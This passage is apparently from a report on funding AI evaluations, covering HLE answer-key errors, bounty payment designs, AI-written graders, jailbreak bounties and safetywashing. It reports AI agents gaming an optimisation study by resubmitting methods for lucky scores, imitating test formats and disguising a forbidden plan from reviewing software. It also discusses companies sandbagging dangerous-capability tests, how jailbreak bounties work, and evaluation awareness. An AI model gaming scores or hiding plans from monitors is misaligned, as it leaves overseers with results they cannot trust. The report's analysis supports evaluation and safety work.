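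One repaired question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The correct answer is exactly 1. The original answer key gave less than 1, on the grounds that hardware introduces tiny numerical differences between the two steps, so a model that understood the method would have been marked wrong.

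On questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14 to 52 percent, which was higher than its 43 percent on the whole corrected test. The other six models whose scores they list show the same pattern. This would be expected if many of these questions had passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong, rather than because they were especially hard. Other explanations are possible. Zhai and colleagues used models to suggest and check repairs, which may have tilted the new keys towards answers that models give, and the 689 uncertain questions may be lowering the overall scores.

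None of the audits can show how much of the error rate came from the payment rule and how much from the difficulty of writing expert questions. A trial that paid some question writers a flat fee and others for questions that models got wrong would show this.

### Piece rates, contests and staged payment

The filter would cause trouble under any form of payment that depended on it, but the form also affects how quickly work arrives. Contests are quick, and the HLE call, which appeared on 16 September 2024, had a deadline of 1 November. A piece rate brings in work at whatever pace authors choose, for as long as the funder keeps paying. Paying in stages is slower because everyone has to wait for decisions, and UK AISI's programme allowed more than four months from its opening to the last submissions.

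Paying in stages takes longer, but it reduces duplication somewhat because the funder sees proposals before anyone builds and can reject repeated ideas. Contest entrants usually can't see each other's work, so several may build the same thing even if the prize rewards novelty. People paid per item can earn more from variations on a format the buyer already accepts than from something new, unless the buyer lowers the price for variations.

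HLE entrants were even more likely than SafeBench entrants to go unpaid. The prize pool came to about $7 per submission, and fewer than one submission in a hundred could win cash. That risk was tolerable for an academic who could write a question in an evening and might earn a co-authorship, and most contributors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. For an agent task that takes weeks to build, a set rate per task with clear criteria reduces the risk, and an early payment for an approved design reduces it further.

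Checking costs vary even more. A contest attracts far more entries than it needs, and the HLE organisers could handle 70,000 only because models automatically rejected about 57,000 of them. Under a piece rate, the buyer must check everything it pays for, and the unit of payment also distorts what people submit. METR pays per hour of solving time, which favours long tasks. UK AISI pays per hour of building time, which favours slow authors. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers seldom use piece rates, and that those who do often monitor quality carefully. A staged programme needs expert attention for each applicant, but its staff can reject a bad idea after reading a few pages. Staged payment is probably the best choice for elaborate agent tasks, while a contest for short questions needs an adequate budget for checking.

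### Paying for accuracy

Holmstrom and Milgrom used a model to show that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that strong incentives for the first do not draw effort away from the second. Under the same arrangement for tests, one person would write the question and someone else, on different terms, would check it.

The most direct check is to pay a *second solver*, an expert who answers the question without seeing the key. In the worked example, 142.5 questions passed the filter. Suppose second solvers get sound questions right 80 percent of the time and match a wrong key 5 percent of the time. If the buyer keeps only the questions on which solver and author agree, it has 76 sound questions and about 2.4 wrong ones, an error rate of 3 percent. It also discards 19 sound questions, probably including the hardest. At two hours per question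 and $100 an hour, second solvers for the 13,000 HLE questions that the models failed would have cost $2.6 million, more than five times the prize pool.

The evidence for second solvers is mostly indirect. The gap between 18 and 25 percent in the HLE organisers' recheck suggests that one checker will flag a fair number of questions that a panel would keep, so a buyer needs some way to settle disagreements. Zhai and colleagues had two independent teams of experts propose each repair, and other experts then chose between the versions or combined them. Paying the solver a fixed fee also avoids a conflict of interest that arose at METR, which let authors share the bounty with their testers, so a tester who reported a fatal flaw could lose money.

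Human baselines also let a buyer pay only for tasks that experts complete and models fail, rather than for any task that models fail. Experts would fail a task with a wrong answer key too, so its submitter would no longer be paid. But baselines do not reveal a grader that is too lenient. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 267 tasks from existing agent tests and discarded 45. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line, 35 of them because the code that read the results counted skipped tests as passes. A person who solved one of those 35 tasks properly would have passed without noticing the error.

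A buyer can also hold back part of the payment until other people have used the test. The case for this is mainly theoretical. A delay lets the buyer observe some of the quality it could not measure on delivery, which puts it closer to the position of the commercial builder's client. The HLE organisers planned to notify winners before publishing the paper, and so before the public could look for mistakes. A six-month delay after the paper came out in January 2025 would have lasted through the organisers' own search for errors and until about the time of FutureHouse's audit. But contributors who need the money soon would be the first to drop out.

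HLE offered rewards for finding errors after publication. By the time this bounty ended on 21 March 2025, Scale AI had received enough reports to remove some questions. It separately removed questions that a web search could easily answer, then replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve and finalized the set at 2,500. The audit that contradicted 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers came out four months later, so the bounty had evidently missed many errors. People looking for a reward have little reason to spend a day checking an obscure question that may turn out to be fine. Error bounties are cheap and worth having, but someone still needs to be paid to check the questions that look correct.

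### When AI agents write the tests

AI agents have made new tests much cheaper to write. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests of scientific data analysis. One agent plans a task, prepares the data and computes the answer. Other agents attempt the task several times, and a judge assesses whether the task has a well-defined answer and how often the agents solved it. If the task is unverifiable or too easy, the first agent revises it and the cycle repeats.

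Agents scored 22.4 percentage points lower on the generated tasks than on human-written ones in computational biology, and 25.5 points lower in materials science. The generated tasks also received higher average quality ratings in those two fields and in clinical imaging. These results are impressive, but the method amounts to applying HLE's filter repeatedly. If the first agent's answer is wrong, the other agents will fail to match it and the task will look hard, so the method relies heavily on the judge to catch such errors.

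Agents are still not very good at writing graders. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write grading programs for 222 tasks, then ran the programs on nearly 5,000 sample solutions that the models had not seen. Depending on the model, the graders rejected 79 to 96 percent of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of the correct ones. Even an agent that solved every task would have scored about 67 percent with the graders written by GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall.

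In one task, a simulated bank employee had to submit a customer's credit-card application and record the reason for closing an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a grader with a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so the grader rejected all nine correct solutions. GPT-6 Astra's own trial solutions also left out the query, so they could not expose the mistake. Most of the wrongful rejections in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed came from graders that rejected every solution to a task. A buyer paying for difficulty would rate such a grader highly, and a company hoping to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability would benefit from the score of zero.

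*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents without special guidance wrote sensible scoring criteria and then implemented them by counting keywords, so reading the plan for an automated test is not enough to catch this problem. With a purpose-built tool, 65 percent of the generated evals ran and gave substantive results on the first attempt. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) treats validity, difficulty and coverage as separate requirements for generated tests. Its method samples varied sequences of tool use and then builds tasks around them, which should reduce the duplication that piece rates encourage.

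When an agent can draft a thousand tasks overnight, paying per draft makes little sense, and checking the drafts becomes the scarce work. Some of that checking is becoming cheap too. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran an AI auditor on 168 existing benchmarks and found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing those tasks changed the ranking of models. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes another auditor that checked 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. It found 83.3 percent of the problems experts had identified in one set of tasks, as well as others that human reviewers had missed.

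An AI auditor works best when it can check the parts of a task against each other, for example by noticing that the grader requires a file the instructions don't mention. It is less reliable on questions at the edge of expert knowledge, where a disagreement with the answer key could mean either that the key is wrong or that the question is too hard for the auditor. The same ambiguity let wrong keys into HLE. Human experts still have to settle these cases, and their time will make up most of the cost.

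A buyer can also test its checkers on cases where it already knows the answer. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested whether Anthropic's tool for generating behavioural evals could distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, and it did so reliably. Yin and colleagues altered individual checks in existing graders to see whether their sample solutions would expose the change. A buyer could similarly slip questions with known errors into a batch and pay human or AI checkers partly by the share they catch, with a deduction for sound questions they reject. Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, so the buyer would have to take them from real mistakes, such as those auditors have already documented in HLE.

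## Bounties for breaking a model's safeguards

Some bounties pay for a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and draws out harmful information. They are modelled on the bug bounties of software security, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their code. An engineer can usually confirm a software bug by repeating the steps in the report, and then fix it. Jailbreaks are harder to confirm and fix, because someone has to judge whether the model's answer was detailed enough to be dangerous, and blocking one prompt may leave similar ones working.

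### Early programmes

OpenAI tried something close to a safety bounty in 2022, when it held a contest for feedback on ChatGPT. It received 1,500 entries and gave 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher thought that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable, and mostly blamed the contest's design, according to Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, a study written in the first half of 2023. The study recommended three kinds of programme, in this order:

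1. An independent organisation or a government defines a dangerous behaviour, and pays members of the public up to $1 million for drawing it out of a released model.
2. An AI company invites the public to report problems, and a panel of experts awards prizes of up to $10,000.
3. An AI company gives trusted people extra access to a private system and pays up to $100,000.

The jailbreak bounties that followed mostly resemble the third kind, but have lower rewards and much narrower targets. Rethink Priorities also warned that a company could use a bounty's confidentiality terms to keep examples of danger from the public, by paying people not to publish what they otherwise would have.

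OpenAI excluded model safety issues from the bug bounty it opened in April 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." By August 2024, Anthropic was already paying invited researchers for finding safety flaws in its released models. That month, it offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet released.

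### How a programme works

Anthropic and OpenAI both run ongoing bounties for *universal* jailbreaks in biology, meaning a single method that works on most or all dangerous questions in the subject. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the scope is this narrow because the company expects an amateur trying to make a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a method that extracts one answer is much less useful to them. The company concedes that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help.

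Applicants have to pass a selection process. For its first bounty on Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. Those who join either company's current programme sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* allows participants to say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to reveal a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit indefinitely.

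The participants then try to get answers to a fixed set of questions. OpenAI's bounty for its GPT-5.5 model used five questions, and Anthropic used ten and later eight. In Anthropic's programmes, a grading model compares each answer with the one a model without safeguards gives to the same question. The participant's answer passes if it earns at least half as many points.

On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the three-month bounty permanent. It may pay smaller sums for partial success, at its discretion. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 on a sliding scale and also judges submissions at its sole discretion.

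Anthropic can often fix a reported weakness within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but a more fundamental flaw may take weeks or months. It also runs its monitoring systems on the bounty participants, which shows whether it would have noticed a real attacker doing the same thing.

### What Anthropic's bounties found

Of the 405 people Anthropic invited, 183 took an active part. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on the bounty (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per hour of work. In its later safeguards report, the company calculated that a skilled person who finds a universal jailbreak in 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at its top rate of $26,000, but this figure doesn't account for people who spend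 50 hours and find nothing.

The system in this test was a prototype that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues also found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading method, and that many high-scoring answers were probably much less useful than their scores implied. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the team traced it to an error in how they had deployed the classifiers and did not count it. Excluding it was reasonable in a study of classifiers, though a real attacker could have used the error just as well.

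In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. There was no prize until the third day, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody succeeded in the first five days and four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, and paid the four entrants a total of $55,000. The money may have helped, but so may the extra time, since each winner needed at least 33 hours.

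The payment rule also affected the quality of the jailbreaks. Answers that passed usually contained less detail than an unprotected model's answers. Anthropic took this as a sign that jailbreaks make a model less capable, but acknowledged that entrants had also moved on to the next question as soon as they reached the passing score. Later bounties paid a 5 percent bonus for each additional answer with at least three-quarters of the unprotected model's detail.

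*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four versions of the safeguard that Anthropic tested by offering bounties, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. It counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets passing answers to at least six of eight questions.

| Version of the safeguard | Queries by participants | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
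|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the production version. It had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks per query, but the numbers are too small to show which version is best. If the production version were no more robust than the previous generation, and each query had the same small chance of success, it would still do at least this well about 15 percent of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between the second and third rows.

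### What zero wins can prove

Suppose that every serious attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and that attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with no wins, set this equal to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. After 100 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent. If each of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty counts as one attempt, the limit is about 1.6 percent. At that rate, 1,000 similar people would produce about 16 universal jailbreaks. If even one of them were posted online, anyone could use it.

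The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Counting the 198,000 queries to the production version would give a limit of 0.0015 percent, but these queries are far from independent, because each person mostly tries variations on the same few ideas. People are a better unit, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many took part in that test. Some participants may not have been trying to break the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues left out users whose queries the classifiers rarely blocked, since they might have joined for other reasons, and Anthropic stopped handing out general credits partly to prevent misuse. In the public challenge, Anthropic's figure of 339 people included only those who got past the first question, so presumably more people tried.

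Even a good count applies only to people like the participants, working for a similar time and reward. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A state or a well-funded criminal group could presumably make a similar effort. Results also depend on when a test stops. Anthropic would have had a perfect record in the public challenge if it had closed after five days.

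OpenAI announced its higher biology reward without saying how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won. If 300 experts had tried and failed, the success rate would probably be below 1 percent, but if only five had, it could be as high as 45 percent (the 3/*n* approximation is too rough for so few attempts).

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for harms its products could cause without an ordinary security flaw. OpenAI (2026) listed three areas: agents that take harmful actions or leak a user's data, disclosure of the company's proprietary information, and ways to bypass its account controls. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in the private biology bounties. The safety and security teams sort reports together and can move them between the two programmes.

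OpenAI's safety bounty had a maximum of $7,500 at launch, compared with $100,000 for its security bounty (Quinn, *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*). In November, OpenAI more than quadrupled the typical security reward for medium to critical flaws and added bonuses that can bring the payment for an exceptional finding to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A researcher who can find either kind of flaw would do better financially to look for security flaws.

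*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay from mid-2026, criticises OpenAI's safety bounty for paying little and rarely. It counts six awards since July 2025, with an average of $250 over the latest three months. It also objects that a flaw must be reproducible at least half the time, and that outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI pays fairly because the company doesn't disclose which reports it accepts or rejects, or why.

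Unless the programme ran privately first, the six awards came in less than four months, not most of a year. That is still slow compared with the security bounty. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that it made 409 awards in its first three years, or more than 11 a month. The $250 average is the safety programme's minimum, so every award in those three months must have been $250. Quinn had found two awards averaging $500 just after the launch, which suggests that OpenAI had paid only about $2,000 for all six. But small payments are common in bug bounties, and the security programme's average at the time was $590.95.

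The 50 percent rule is narrower than the essay implies. OpenAI's announcement applies it to attacks in which a stranger's text takes over a user's agent. The programme's rules, which the essay quotes, also allow less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher proves that the result was not a fluke. These requirements are a sensible way to avoid wasting staff time, but the bar is still too high for agents. An attack that works one time in 20 would take over about 500 agents if it reached 10,000 of them.

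OpenAI excludes jailbreaks because it considers them too complex for the kind of fix a security team normally makes, a reason that has changed little since 2023. Google's bounty, which pays up to $20,000 for AI flaws, also excludes them. The essay's author thinks the most likely explanation for the few awards is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but nobody outside the company can check this without knowing how many reports it received. OpenAI could publish that number, and the number it rejected for each reason, without helping an attacker.

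### Reporting a flaw outside a bounty

Many people look for flaws without joining a programme, and some risk legal trouble by doing so. A company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which testing a model can involve. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 2025 paper in which 34 authors ask companies to offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules for testing. This would remove the most immediate legal threat, but it would not bind prosecutors or other companies.

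Longpre and Appel also want companies to pay bounties for a wider range of flaws, including failures of safety and trustworthiness, and to accept anonymous reports. Each report would follow a standard form and state how often the bad output appears. A company could then weigh a flaw's frequency against its severity without needing a fixed cut-off such as OpenAI's 50 percent.

Their other main proposal is a central body that would pass each report to every company it affects, because a flaw in one model often exists in others. Anthropic's confidentiality terms make this kind of sharing harder, because a participant who suspects that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model needs Anthropic's consent before warning the competitor.

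A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in 2026 showed why the definition of a serious flaw matters. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from other models and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources, as Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek. The US government also ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model, and the company withdrew it from everyone to comply. Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. If that is right, the government acted on a flaw that probably would not have qualified for the top reward in a jailbreak bounty. When Anthropic restored access, it published a draft scale for rating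 the severity of jailbreaks, which could eventually give companies and governments a common standard.

A central body would still depend on companies to act on the reports it sent them. On 5 December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still worked and that the company was not answering emails about it. The researcher had described several such flaws in July with collaborators from SEI CERT, a US centre that has long coordinated reports of software flaws.

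## How a test in demand changes what companies build

A company can patch a reported jailbreak and move on. A published test can have a longer effect, because a company that reports its score will run the test again on each new model and want the score to improve. Some funders pay for tests for this reason, hoping that companies will work on a neglected problem once it has a score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) opens by quoting the computer scientist David Patterson, who said that, for better or worse, "benchmarks shape a field".

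### From a funder's request to a training run

Suppose a foundation worries that models flatter their users. If it pays for a test and everything goes well, the test gains influence in roughly this order:

1. The foundation describes the failure it cares about and pays a team to measure it. Coefficient Giving, for example, has asked for research on inputs that lead a model to pursue an undesirable goal competently, although nobody told it to.
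2. The team publishes the test with code that is easy to run, and a company puts its model's score in a system card.
3. Rivals report the same test, and customers and journalists start comparing the scores.
4. A company that compares badly assigns people to improve its score.
5. Those people change how they train the model, often by adding examples that resemble the test's tasks.
6. The next model does better. Once every leading model scores well, the test no longer separates them, and someone has to pay for a harder one.

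Many tests probably never get past the second step. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) lists scores on 212 benchmarks among the information Anthropic supplied about its models' capabilities. Nobody can give each of 212 scores much thought, and a new safety test has to compete with all of them for attention.

A test that gets noticed can influence a company in three ways. It can draw *attention* to a problem, so that staff know it exists and how common it is, though they may do nothing about it. It can become a *training target*, a score that a team tries to raise. Or it can become a *release condition*, where the company uses the result to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards.

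A company wants a good score on a sycophancy test, so it may train the model to pass without fixing the underlying fault. On a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, the company would prefer a low score, because a high one brings restrictions. It may therefore be tempted to test half-heartedly, with a weak scaffold or too few trials.

### Three cases

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of the truth. Researchers at Anthropic published some of the best-known early tests for it in 2022 and 2023, so this work began at a company rather than a foundation. The tests had little visible effect elsewhere for a long time. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company then admitted that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, more than two years after the first public tests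 appeared, and said it would add one. In August, its system card for GPT-5 included a sycophancy score, on which the main model did nearly three times better than GPT-4o.

Anthropic's models have changed too. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This is a likely side effect of discouraging flattery, and Anthropic could detect it only because it also measured these replies.

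The sycophancy tests eventually became training targets, and later models improved. But it apparently took a public embarrassment to get OpenAI to act. Once the company wanted a fix, the tests gave it a way to check whether the fix had worked.

There is less evidence of change in how models handle mental health. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes its mental health results as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. Perhaps both models already did well, or perhaps nobody was trying to raise the score. It is too early to look for an effect from the $5 million wellbeing programme, but it should eventually produce tests written by outsiders. Because grantees must let any developer use these tests, the programme may end up influencing Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic itself.

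The third case, virology, is the best example of an outside test that matters. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model solves practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, built it with the Center for AI Safety and others. OpenAI and xAI have reported results on SecureBio's virology questions. Anthropic counts the test towards its CB-1 threshold, which covers help with making known chemical and biological weapons. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added a note crediting the Center's contribution to this evaluation.

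Anthropic adds extra safeguards to a model it treats as having reached CB-1. Opus 5.5 is one such model, and it shipped with the same expanded biological protections as Fable 5. CB-2 is a higher threshold, for help with new kinds of weapon. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached it, partly because the model still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

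Safeguards of this kind affect what customers can buy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. The safeguards also block some harmless requests, which gives the company a reason to refine them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

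VCT is only one part of the evidence on biology, and Anthropic set the threshold and decided what would follow from crossing it. The outsiders supplied a measurement that the company had already promised to act on. This suggests that a funder who wants to change a company's behaviour should look for a threshold, in the company's own safety framework or in a law, that lacks a good test. However, the steering argument matters most for problems that no customer complains about and no framework mentions, such as how models treat the interests of animals, and none of these three cases involves such a problem.

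### The larger market for training tasks

Companies also buy tasks to make their models more capable, and they spend far more on this than on safety tests. An *RL environment* is an automatically scored task that a company uses to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make it more likely to act as it did in the successful attempts.

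The capture-the-flag test described at the beginning would work as an RL environment without changes. An evaluator runs it ten times and records how often the model succeeds. A training team runs it thousands of times, and the model gets better at breaking into servers. The builder of a good hacking test can therefore sell it to the staff who worry about hacking or to the staff who want a more capable product, and the second group has more money. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, 200 times the budget of the wellbeing programme.

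This gives people who are good at building agent tasks a financial reason to build them for training. It also weakens the steering argument, because a funder who pays for a test of a dangerous ability may be paying for a better way to teach it. Keeping the tasks secret helps, and so does a contract that forbids training on them (FrontierMath led to the best-known dispute over what a company may do with a test it paid for). But secrecy protects only those particular tasks, and the company can buy similar ones elsewhere.

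Practice on similar tasks damages some tests more than others, depending on what they measure. A model that has practised on hundreds of similar networks is better at hacking, so its higher score on a hacking test is correct, even if unwelcome. For a test of honesty, the same kind of practice could make a model honest in general or only in situations that resemble the test, and the score may not show which.

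### Safety scores that track capability

Some tests described as safety tests mostly measure general ability. Ren and colleagues wanted to know which tests make it easy for a company to present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which they call *safetywashing*.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability tests, including mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that varies most between the models. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A result of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means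 that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

| Test | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Social bias | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −37.3% |
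| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, a capability score that captures 71 percent of the variation should correlate at about 84 percent (the square root of 0.71) with a typical capability test. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore tracked general ability almost as closely as the capability tests did. A company could have raised its score on the first four tests in the table just by training a larger model.

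Small choices in a test's design greatly changed its correlation with capability. The correlation is positive for one half of BBQ and negative for the other, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results from the wrong half as a safety measure. Design also mattered for tests of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with plain accuracy, while another measure had 20.1 percent. Ren and colleagues concluded that it is hard to guess in advance which tests will be independent of capability, and asked developers of new safety tests to report the correlation.

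Scores on a test like ETHICS correlate with general capability, so a funder who pays for such a test is rewarding companies for improvements they were going to make anyway. This correlation is less damaging to other kinds of test, such as dangerous-capability evaluations, which are supposed to track capability.

These figures are also old. They show how scores varied across a group of models such as Llama-3 70B when hardly anyone was working on those scores. The more capable models in that group were more sycophantic, yet Sonnet 5 is less sycophantic than its predecessor. But Anthropic also says that Sonnet 5 is less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models, which is the pattern Ren and colleagues warned about. This might be because capability improves the scores, or because Anthropic puts more safety work into its most powerful models.

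### Optimising a safety score on purpose

A better way to test whether a safety score can move independently of capability is to try to change the score while holding capability steady. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try this for ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, social bias and compliance with jailbreaks. The experiment also tests *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

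For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results but were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use any data from the tests.

The score came from three to five public tests of the same failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

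share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. They combined the test results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore get no credit, although its ordinary average would be 60 percent. They also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

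The agents made progress on all ten failures. On another test they never saw, the top-ranked method beat the original model every time. The improvements mostly held up in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So a safety score can rise without a rise in capability, and the gain can carry over to tests that nobody optimised for. But the gains did not generalise when the agents worked on a single test. A foundation that pays for one test of a neglected problem may therefore get models that pass that test but few others. It would do much better to pay for several tests built by different people.

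Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with AI safety experience $150 an hour, for up to eight hours each, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for the humans.

The comparison favors the agents because their result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck, whereas the humans each submitted an idea and could not revise it. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would still be about 8 points too high on average. The unseen test is therefore better evidence.

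Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher number with luck. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others wrote training data that imitated the format of a test, or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewing software. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but the agents were not trying very hard to hide it, and a 2.4 percent rate among agents working on safety is not reassuring.

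Earlier studies had reported similar results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. In another Anthropic study, agents recovered 97 percent of the gap between a weakly supervised model and one trained on correct answers, for about $18,000.

The method also seems to work on large models. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. With only about 2,400 training examples, it brought the model's score in simulated audits to 65 percent. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72 percent. The audits covered only the same ten failures, so the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

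### Problems without a test

If an agent can reduce a measurable failure in two days for a few hundred dollars, the harder work is deciding what to measure and building a test good enough to optimise against. This strengthens the case for funding new tests. It also means that problems without a test will fall further behind, because agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues make this point about failures that are new or rare, or that were too mild in earlier models for anyone to write a test. They add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive.

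Agents are much less impressive at deciding what is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the answer key 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with it 60 percent of the time. Guessing at random would score at least that high about one time in 25, so the model was probably better than chance, but not by much.

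*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. This problem is common to hard-to-measure work and is one reason tests of such work are scarce.

Chen and colleagues suggest that humans choose or build the tests and agents look for methods that improve the scores. For now, this division of labour seems right, and it gives considerable influence to whoever pays for the tests. Anthropic's wellbeing grants, for instance, could determine which kinds of harm to users automated work will address over the next few years.

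### When the model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, undermines that assumption.

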